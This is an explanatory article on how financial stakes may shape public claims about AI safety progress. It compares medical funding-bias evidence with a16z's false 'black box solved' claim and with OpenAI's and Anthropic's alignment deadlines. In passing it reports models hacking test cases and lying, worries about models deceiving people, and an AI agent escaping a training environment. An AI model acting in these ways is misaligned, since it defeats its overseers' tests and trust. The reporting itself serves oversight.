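# Financial conflicts of interest in public claims about AI safety progress

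## Financial stakes and claims about AI safety

A financial conflict of interest exists when money a person stands to gain or lose could sway a judgment that others rely on. Medicine has had rules about such conflicts for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), the problem particularly affects judgments about how safe AI systems are and how close researchers have come to making them safe. Many of the people best placed to make these judgments work for AI companies, own shares in them, or depend on grants from people who do. Their judgments reach legislators, customers and investors, few of whom can examine the evidence themselves.

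### Conflict, bias and dishonesty

Medical guidelines still use the definition of a conflict of interest that the US Institute of Medicine wrote in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. A secondary interest is something else the person might gain, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. For someone who tells the public how safe an AI system is, the primary interest is accuracy, and the secondary interest may be a share price.

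Most secondary interests are legitimate, and the Institute's committee did not think money was more corrupting than ambition or friendship. Policies focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate.

By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone. Bias is an actual skew in judgment, and a person with no money at stake can still be very biased, for instance out of loyalty to a theory. Dishonesty is saying what one believes to be false. The committee noted that even small gifts may influence decisions, possibly without the person's knowledge, so an expert's sincere report of feeling no pressure does not prove that there is none. Pointing out the conflict describes the expert's situation and does not accuse the expert of anything.

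### Alignment, interpretability and tractability claims

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers train a language model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. They train the model first on a vast body of text and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, but the score only approximates what people want. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, gave examples from earlier models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack test cases, which means getting a program to pass its tests without making it work, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. A more serious worry, which Leike also described, is that a model could act on its own, pick up goals that nobody intended, and deceive people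 in pursuing them.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing, and why, by examining its internal workings. A model is a very large set of numbers produced by training, so its developers can run it without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that track a recognisable concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted. This matters for alignment because a deceptive model could also behave well in tests, and a reliable reading of its internals might distinguish it from a model that is not deceptive. But explaining even a thousand patterns can leave most of the computation unexplained, and researchers have no agreed threshold for calling interpretability "solved".

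A tractability claim is a public statement about how solvable a safety problem is, how much of it researchers have solved, or when they will solve it. Leike made one in his subtitle, which says alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He qualified it in a remark that appears in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that a solvable problem can still need people to do the work. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for the company's staff, and he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". Both men have a fairly good opinion of today's models and call the problem unsolved in their titles, but Leike's subtitle adds that it looks solvable, while Hubinger's title adds that it is hard. Their shared employer may influence them, but it did not determine which point each chose to emphasize.

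A speaker's financial interests can easily influence claims about AI safety progress, because the terms are loose and nobody can check a forecast before its date arrives. It helps to ask exactly what the speaker claimed, who stood to gain, what the evidence was at the time, and what has happened since.

### Who gains from saying what

| Stake | What it tends to reward saying | Why |
|---|---|---|
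| Founders' and employees' shares in an AI company | The problem is nearly solved, or this company leads on it | Shares rise when customers buy and legislators hold back |
| A venture fund's holdings in AI start-ups | The problem is nearly solved, or was never serious | Strict rules would cost the start-ups money |
| A grant from a donor who owns AI shares | The problem is grave and the grantee's work helps, but the donor's company is not the worst offender | The grantee needs the donor's concern and also the donor's goodwill |
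| A hoped-for job at an AI company | Nothing that would offend the company | The company chooses whom to hire |
| Hoped-for donations to a campaign | The problem is grave and urgent | Alarmed people give more |

These are tendencies inferred from who pays whom, and a single holding can create incentives in both directions. A company that warns of its own technology's dangers also advertises the technology's power, and it may welcome rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. A venture fund that backs safety-testing firms would profit from alarm about AI. Anyone raising money for safety research benefits most from the view that the danger is serious but can be reduced with effort. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Transformer also quotes, holds roughly that view, writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Safety organisations would gain if donors believed him,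 though he may well be right.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting medical trials, lists salaries, grants, stock, options, fees for speaking or advice, and patents as financial ties. The list doesn't include the hope of a job or donation, since no money has changed hands yet and there is nothing to declare. Existing ties can also go undeclared. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that an article on AI regulation had 17 authors, five of whom had undeclared financial ties.

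### What medicine found about funding

There is little direct evidence on how much money influences statements about AI safety, but a great deal for medicine. The standard medical summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 earlier papers, each of which grouped drug or device studies by funder and compared their outcomes. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) puts the number of trials in those papers at more than 8,000.

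Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often than independently funded ones, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, 63 or 64 in 100 industry-funded studies would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). They graded the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval was too wide to be useful.

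More surprisingly, the reviewers found that industry studies did no worse on the usual checks of study quality, which cover whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients were lost to follow-up, and whether outcomes went unreported. Industry studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. A reader relying on these checks would therefore have missed the skew in their results. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that her main concern was that no standard tool counts sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

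Companies may fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, so Sismondo is a little quick to read the Cochrane review as proof that funding biases outcomes. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same comparators under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth, its maker, funded alone, but in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker funded the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker comparators, so a raw comparison like the Cochrane review's mixes selection with bias.

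Newer estimates are smaller. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of eight studies in which industry funding exaggerated treatment effects by 5% on average, which is consistent with chance. Where the funder had a strong hand in design, analysis or reporting, the figure was 12% (3% to 19%), so the funder's control over a study seems to matter more than the funding itself. Personal financial ties may matter too, and they are a closer parallel to an AI researcher who holds shares. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline for trial protocols, cites a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive outcome were about three times as high when an author had a financial tie. Adjusting for who funded the trial did not shrink the association. It may not be causal, however, since companies may seek out investigators who are working on promising drugs.

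The pattern also has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without industry funding reported larger effects than those with it. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded papers had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others.

None of these percentages applies to AI, where a forecast about alignment has no control group and no standard outcome. Financial interests may still bias such forecasts in the same way.

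### How bias enters without fraud

In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, Smith (2005), who had been an editor at the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, for almost 25 years, argued that drug companies get the results they want by asking the "right" questions. Fiddling the data, he argued, would be crude, and reviewers might catch it.

Financial interests can influence which questions researchers ask, before any data exist. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Even if every project were sound, the research as a whole would still mislead. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern at five large AI companies,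 whose safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. But the figure for six leading universities was 6%, so commercial motive can explain only a little of the neglect. Strauss and colleagues also have a stake, since they work for a project on AI disclosure and recommend more disclosure.

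The result of a comparison can depend heavily on what a product is tested against, and how. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006) examined trials in which makers of antipsychotic drugs tested them against each other. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of 30 abstracts, though the drugs cannot all be better than one another. Some trials sponsored by competitors of risperidone's maker allowed doses of up to 12 mg a day, although the evidence favoured 4 to 8 mg and higher doses caused more side effects. Others capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose. The paper acknowledges that it could not prove these choices had changed the results. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to compare a new model's misbehaviour with that of a competitor's model or only with that of its own previous model.

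Smith's list of methods also includes measuring several outcomes in a trial and publishing the ones that came out well. Some of the antipsychotic reports gave results only for patients with complete readings, although an analysis that included dropouts had found no significant difference. AI developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from, so they too could publish only the favorable results.

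The last route is wording, on which the evidence from medicine is mixed. In Cochrane's figures, the conclusions of industry studies agreed with their results less often than the conclusions of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). But *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found no clear link between industry funding and spin (1.08, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34). Wording, such as the choice between "solvable" and "solved", could easily matter more in tractability claims, which often have few results behind them.

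Sismondo argues that focusing on conflicted researchers overlooks the main actor in most company-sponsored trials, which is the company itself, acting in its own interest. The company and its contractors design the study, analyse it and write it up. Similarly, in much AI safety research, one firm builds the model, chooses the tests and publishes the findings.

### How much to discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives a way to put a number on the discount. Let *p* be the listener's belief in a claim before hearing it, *a* the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. After hearing the claim, the listener's belief should be:

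$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some safety problem is close to solved. A speaker with nothing at stake, who would say it is close to solved 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false, makes the claim. The listener's estimate rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If the speaker instead owns shares that would gain, and would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, the estimate rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. The estimates differ because the disinterested speaker is 4 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, while the shareholder is only about 1.3 times as likely.

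The shareholder's silence would be more informative than the claim. If that speaker passes up a chance to call the problem nearly solved, belief that it is nearly solved drops from 30% to 12.5%. Statements against interest, which would cost the speaker money if people believed them, can be informative for the same reason, since a speaker with that much to lose would rarely make them if they were false.

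Nobody knows *a* and *b* for a real speaker, and the numbers above assume a strong bias. The shareholder makes the claim twice as often overall as the disinterested speaker (76% of the time against 38%), whereas the Cochrane ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34. Rates of 85% and 36% would fit that milder ratio and leave the listener about 50% confident in the claim. A listener who dismisses everything a company says is assuming a far larger bias than studies in medicine have found. Psychologists have used experiments with paid advisers to test whether people discount by anything like the right amount.

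Some would call it a fallacy to answer a claim by pointing to the finances of the person making it, since the claim is true or false whoever makes it. The National Academies chapter answers a version of this objection made by professionals, "Judge my decision" and not my finances. It replies that many of the people a decision affects are in no position to judge it, and that those who are competent to judge it may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred.

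The objection is right about arguments whose every step can be inspected, but not about testimony. If a company publishes a method along with the code and the model, outsiders can run it, and who owns the shares soon stops mattering. When a company reports that its internal tests went well, the listener has only the company's word. According to Strauss and colleagues, the records needed to check such a report, including user logs, incident reports and internal evaluations, mostly stay inside the companies. A financial stake is a reason to give the report less weight, but it is not evidence that the report is false. As long as the speaker is at least a little more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false, hearing the claim should never make the listener believe it less than before. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who lives on donations and calls the problem hopeless.

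## Andreessen Horowitz's claim that AI's opacity had been solved

In late 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told US senators, President Biden and the British Parliament that researchers had solved the "black box" problem in AI. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal workings they can't follow. Interpretability researchers replied that the claim was false, and a partner at the firm and a prominent signatory later agreed with them. The remaining questions are how the claim got into the documents and how much the firm's financial interests contributed to it.

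### One sentence in four documents

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, wrote of AI's opacity in October 2023 that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The claim appeared in his written statement for an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings at which senators heard from experts. His partner Martin Casado repeated the sentence word for word that December in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023).

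An open letter to Biden and Andreessen Horowitz's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry made the claim in slightly different words. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page accompanying a book that argues against building superhuman AI, quotes the claim that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Both versions added that this ensured the integrity of "open source code models", but neither named an advance.

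| Document | Date | Verb | Who put their name to it | What readers could see of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's Senate statement | October 2023 | "solved" | Marc Andreessen | The Senate's web page gave his position at the firm |
| Letter to President Biden | By 3 November 2023 | "resolved" | Andreessen, his co-founder Ben Horowitz, Yann LeCun, John Carmack, Tyler Cowen and others | The founders signed, and the firm posted the letter on its own account |
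| Casado's Senate statement | 6 December 2023 | "solved" | Martin Casado | The text mentions neither the firm nor its investments |
| Evidence to the House of Lords | After the letter to Biden | "resolved" | The firm | The firm submitted it under its own name |

The date of the British evidence is the least certain. *If Anyone Builds It* places it after the letter, although the inquiry's call for evidence had closed in September, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The later date fits the text, which looks like an American document with the country changed. Casado called America a "technological beacon", and Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* gives that role to the UK.

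*Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists Andreessen as "Co-founder & General Partner". A reader could guess from this that he had money in AI, but would have needed a list of his holdings to know which companies he had invested in and how much. Casado disclosed even less. In his statement, he warned that licensing rules would sideline start-ups that "inject fresh innovation", without mentioning that he invested in start-ups for a living.

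### The firm's stake

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) owned shares in AI companies, including some that built on open-source models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-source model, which suits start-ups that cannot afford to train their own. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the firm argued that such tools are cheap to access and likely to become the cornerstone of AI development by start-ups. In its notes to a 2025 podcast episode with Casado, a16z called open-source AI "not just ideology, but business strategy".

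The rules under discussion could have cost these companies money. Shortly before the letter, Biden had signed an executive order under which the government would develop guidelines for testing and approving AI models. The Press Herald reported that some investors and founders saw Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's support for regulation as a ploy to lock in their lead. In an interview for Axios's *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz similarly called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms have bent the rules in their own favour.

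Some of the other signatories also had stakes. LeCun ran AI research at Meta, which released its models openly, and Carmack, a well-known programmer, had a start-up that aimed to build human-level AI.

The complaint about regulatory capture may have been right, but it does not depend on whether anyone can see inside a model.

### Why the argument needed the sentence

Casado's case for open source began with security. He argued that when programmers publish the code of ordinary software, thousands of people can read it and find the flaws, and that this scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". He ended that paragraph with the black-box sentence, which addressed an obvious objection to comparing AI models with ordinary software. Programmers can read ordinary code, but thousands of people can look at the numbers in a published AI model without learning how it will respond to a request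 for help with a weapon, so the comparison works only if somebody has learned to interpret those numbers.

Even if somebody had solved AI's opacity, the firm's conclusion would not follow. Reading a model's reasoning might show that the model was dangerous, and its developers could not recall the copies once they had published the model.

Andreessen Horowitz could have made the weaker but true claim that open models let outside researchers examine a model's internals without asking a company's permission. That is a good argument for openness, though it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary. The firm can evidently argue for open models without claiming that AI's opacity has been solved. In 2026 it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose closing lines appeal to opportunity, competition and American leadership.

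In the same statement, Casado complained that people who warn of human extinction offer "minimal or no data", and he asked for "factual, data-driven analysis". He offered no data for the claim that the black-box problem was solved.

### What researchers could read in 2023

A language model passes signals through layers of simple units, often called neurons. Researchers had hoped to explain a model by finding what each neuron responds to. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so knowing what each one responds to explains little about the model.

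In October 2023 Anthropic reported progress with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Because of that limit, each pattern tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, and researchers can see which concepts are active as the model processes a sentence.

Anthropic had done this with a small, single-layer model. A major worry was that the method might not work on the far larger models that companies were selling. A list of active concepts also does not fully explain how the model gets from them to its answer.

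Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024, five months after Casado's statement. It found many recognisable patterns, but the collection was incomplete. The company also had no rigorous way to check that the patterns matched what the model was computing. Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on undeclared ties in AI policy, had published ten predictions about what this work would achieve. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he judged that it had achieved three of them. He did not think it had shown that the method could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as rival techniques could.

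A demonstration from late 2024 gives a better picture of the state of the art. Language models then often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which parts of a small open model were active when it made this mistake, and found some that they had linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote If Anyone Builds It, recalls applauding because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. He also points out that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. Yudkowsky has campaigned for years on the dangers of AI and has received philanthropic money for his work, so he too has a stake in how hard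 the problem looks. However, anyone can try the demonstration.

The problem remained unsolved afterwards. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, set out what was left to do. In 2026, SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026) still described researchers as struggling to map small parts of a model.

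### The replies and the retractions

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's later campaign against California's AI safety bill SB 1047, also quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don’t understand how neural networks work".

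These critics had interests too. Nanda worked for one of the companies that the order's opponents accused of wanting rules to shut out competitors, and his field attracts money partly because its central problem is unsolved. But he and Gao were admitting that their employers did not understand their own products, which was unlikely to help sell them. Readers also did not have to take the critics' word, because if someone had solved the problem, the firm could have answered them by naming the method.

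Carmack explained that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Casado acknowledged when pressed that the statement was untrue. *Lies and deception* calls this a retraction, but adds that he still had the claim pinned online several months later.

A retraction on social media does not reach a committee that received the original claim. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there is no known attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government. Casado's Senate statement still contains the sentence. The entries from late April to October 2024 in the House of Lords inquiry's list of publications, UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), include ministers' letters and the government's response, but no correction from the firm. The firm could have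 written privately, but there is no sign that it did.

Not everyone in Parliament seems to have accepted the claim. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI and wanted stronger testing of outputs where nobody could follow the models' reasoning, as Wired-Gov reported.

### Motivated reasoning or careless drafting

*Links For February 2024* (2024), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that the firm either did not understand the basics of the field it was investing in or was committing perjury. Carmack's remark points to a third possibility, that someone wrote a convenient sentence and the people who signed it never checked it.

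Some evidence suggests carelessness. The firm reused its text from one government to the next. Colin McNamara, an engineer who says he signed the letter, summarised it in *Open Source AI* (2023) without mentioning the black-box claim, so he may not have realised he was endorsing that claim. The firm has also published falsehoods that earned it nothing. In *A Remarkable Assertion from A16Z*, the novelist Neal Stephenson complained that the firm had said on its website that several of his best-known books literally stop mid-sentence. They do not, and his best guess was that someone had pasted in AI-generated text without checking it.

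The mistake helped the firm, but this is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. Suppose that a motivated writer's errors always favour the firm, and that a careless writer's errors favour it half the time. One favourable error then only doubles the odds that the writer was motivated rather than careless. Finding the same sentence in four documents adds little, because a single error can be copied. And since nearly every sentence in a lobbying document argues for the sender, even careless errors there will mostly be favourable, so a favourable error raises the odds of motive by less than double.

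Both explanations can be true, since people tend to check a claim less carefully when they want it to be true.

The firm's drafts would help distinguish between these explanations. They might show what source the writer had for "recent advances", whether anyone with technical knowledge objected, and why someone changed "solved" to "resolved" without asking whether either was true. It would also help to know what the firm told its investors about interpretability that autumn, since misleading them could have cost it money. An outsider could check a large sample of the firm's factual errors, including those outside its lobbying, to see whether it corrects errors that hurt its interests faster than errors that help them.

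On the evidence so far, carelessness plausibly explains most of the signatures, but it doesn't explain the missing correction well. By then Casado and Carmack knew the sentence was false, and they could easily have written to the two governments. Self-interest would explain their silence, but so would the indifference Carmack professed. Neither explanation shows that anyone knew the claim was false when they made it, so *Lies and deception* goes beyond the evidence in calling it a lie.

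### Did the labs' publicity cause the error?

In *EIS XIII*, Casper put part of the blame on Anthropic. He argued that the company oversold its interpretability research and that its publicity seemed to have led to the claim in Andreessen Horowitz's policy document. He wrote that each new paper came with a round of posts from the company and its staff announcing groundbreaking progress.

Commenters on the post objected that Anthropic had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. One pointed to Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research and had just told the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". Another thought Andreessen Horowitz was telling governments bald-faced lies rather than falling for anyone's hype. Casper called the objections "basically fair". He still thought that headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce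 interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misconception, and that it was reasonable to ask researchers to write with hostile readers in mind.

The dates weaken both sides' examples. That headline claim and Olah's remark both date from May 2024, months after the firm's documents, so neither can have influenced them. Only the publicity of October 2023 could have, and Andreessen submitted his statement that same month. By Casper's own account, Anthropic's announcements always included a line saying that progress remained to be made before interpretability was solved, so anyone who had read one to the end would have known that the problem was still open. Anthropic does gain from looking like the company that is making AI less opaque, and its announcements may have made the claim sound plausible to people outside the field, but nobody has shown that whoever drafted the sentence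 had read them.

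## OpenAI's and Anthropic's target dates for alignment and interpretability

Andreessen Horowitz told governments that researchers had already solved the problem of AI's opacity. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do the research, made more careful claims and attached dates to them. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set the company a four-year deadline for working out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company wanted interpretability to detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neither deadline had passed by early December 2026, but OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers had changed direction.

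A goal is what a company will try to do, a forecast is what the writer expects to happen, and a promise is what the company has committed to do. A company can miss an ambitious goal without having made a bad forecast or broken a promise.

| | OpenAI, July 2023 | Amodei, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 |
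| Forecast | "Optimistic" that a concerted effort can solve the problem, with no probability | A strong bet on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years |
| Promise | 20% of the computing power secured so far, over four years | No figure, but Anthropic is "doubling down" |
| Deadline | July 2027 | The start or the end of 2027, depending on how one reads "by" |

### OpenAI's four-year goal

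Leike, who now works for Anthropic, and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that they had no way to control a superintelligent AI and warned that one could cause human extinction. The usual method of aligning models relies on people judging their output, which people could not do reliably for an AI far smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help people assess its work. The team would also search models' behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

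According to a footnote, a solution had to come with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community, so OpenAI couldn't declare success on its own. Leike and Sutskever also called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that "we're not guaranteed to succeed". But their opening lines left out these caveats and said that OpenAI was starting a team "to solve this problem within four years", so journalists who dropped the caveats were following the company's own summary.

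Leike and Sutskever worked for a company that paid its staff partly in equity, and Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in it that January. Their announcement could help OpenAI hire researchers and show regulators that it took the danger seriously. They called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem" just before they asked researchers to apply for jobs. Still, few companies would try to raise their value by admitting that they can't control the product they are trying to build, so financial interest does not explain the whole announcement.

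*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, an outside commentary on the announcement, welcomed the pledge as a "meaningful commitment of serious firepower" but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

### The promised compute

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept that wording and quoted Leike's remark that this was "not a small amount". Others simplified the pledge. The South China Morning Post wrote in a headline that the project would use up a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Shapira wrote in an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that the company would give 20% of its compute resources to the new team. But OpenAI had pledged the compute to the alignment problem,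 and expected many teams to contribute.

The phrase "to date" matters for a company that is growing fast. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 capacity would be 10% of its 2024 capacity and only 2.5% of its 2026 capacity. OpenAI could keep its literal promise while devoting a shrinking share of its capacity to alignment.

OpenAI seems to have fallen well short of its compute pledge to the Superalignment team, at least while the team existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for more chips between quarterly budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn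 that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI could still argue that it hadn't broken its promise, because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team received 1–2% of compute. That is less than even 5% a year, although the two percentages may refer to different totals.

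The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had sharply reduced the number of long-term safety researchers at the company.

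Money is an obvious explanation, since chips used by the alignment team couldn't be used to train or run products. Office politics is another. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and took no further part in running the team after Altman returned. Five sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after that, and some said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which fits the commercial explanation better. The sources took a financial risk in talking to Kahn, and spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or, under exit agreements that penalised criticism, their vested equity.

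### What OpenAI has said since

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company's safety efforts had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing the models then in development over theoretical work on controlling future ones. This was a reasonable research strategy, but it addressed a different problem from the one OpenAI had set out to solve in 2023.

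The company's claims have tended to follow that strategy. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman called the new Astra "our most aligned model yet" and said that much of its compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI may well have spent more on alignment than the 2023 pledge required, given how much its computing power has grown, but no one can check this without its internal accounts.

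"Most aligned yet" compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, and an improvement on those models may also be harder to verify than it used to be. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey works for Anthropic, but he reports the same trend in Anthropic's models.

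In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also wrote that an AI agent's escape from a closed training environment had led OpenAI to pause training and testing of its strongest models in September. They said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would also constrain OpenAI's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to want them.

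The executives would probably not write like this seven months before their deadline if they thought they were about to solve superintelligence alignment. Leike doesn't think anyone has solved it either, as the title of his January 2026 essay makes clear.

His idea of an automated alignment researcher outlasted his team. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a version of it at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Kirchner was one of the researchers who had left OpenAI in 2024. They assigned each AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, a single failing such as deception or flattery. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and then improved it. The best methods substantially reduced all ten failings studied and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods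 of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

These failings all have public benchmarks, so an agent can measure its progress. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that people cannot easily check, such as supervising a system smarter than its supervisors, which was the problem OpenAI had set out to solve.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal many kinds of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Researchers would scan a model, train it to correct the faults they found, and scan it again.

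He based his optimism on recent results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million recognisable concepts in one commercial model and had begun to trace how some of them connect. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity for "Dallas" sets off activity for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one group of researchers planted a fault in a model and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

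He acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a few of the millions of connected groups he expected to exist, and he wrote that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Three months earlier, Lindsey and two other Anthropic researchers had co-written the review with Sharkey and many others, so the company was not hiding how much remained to be done.

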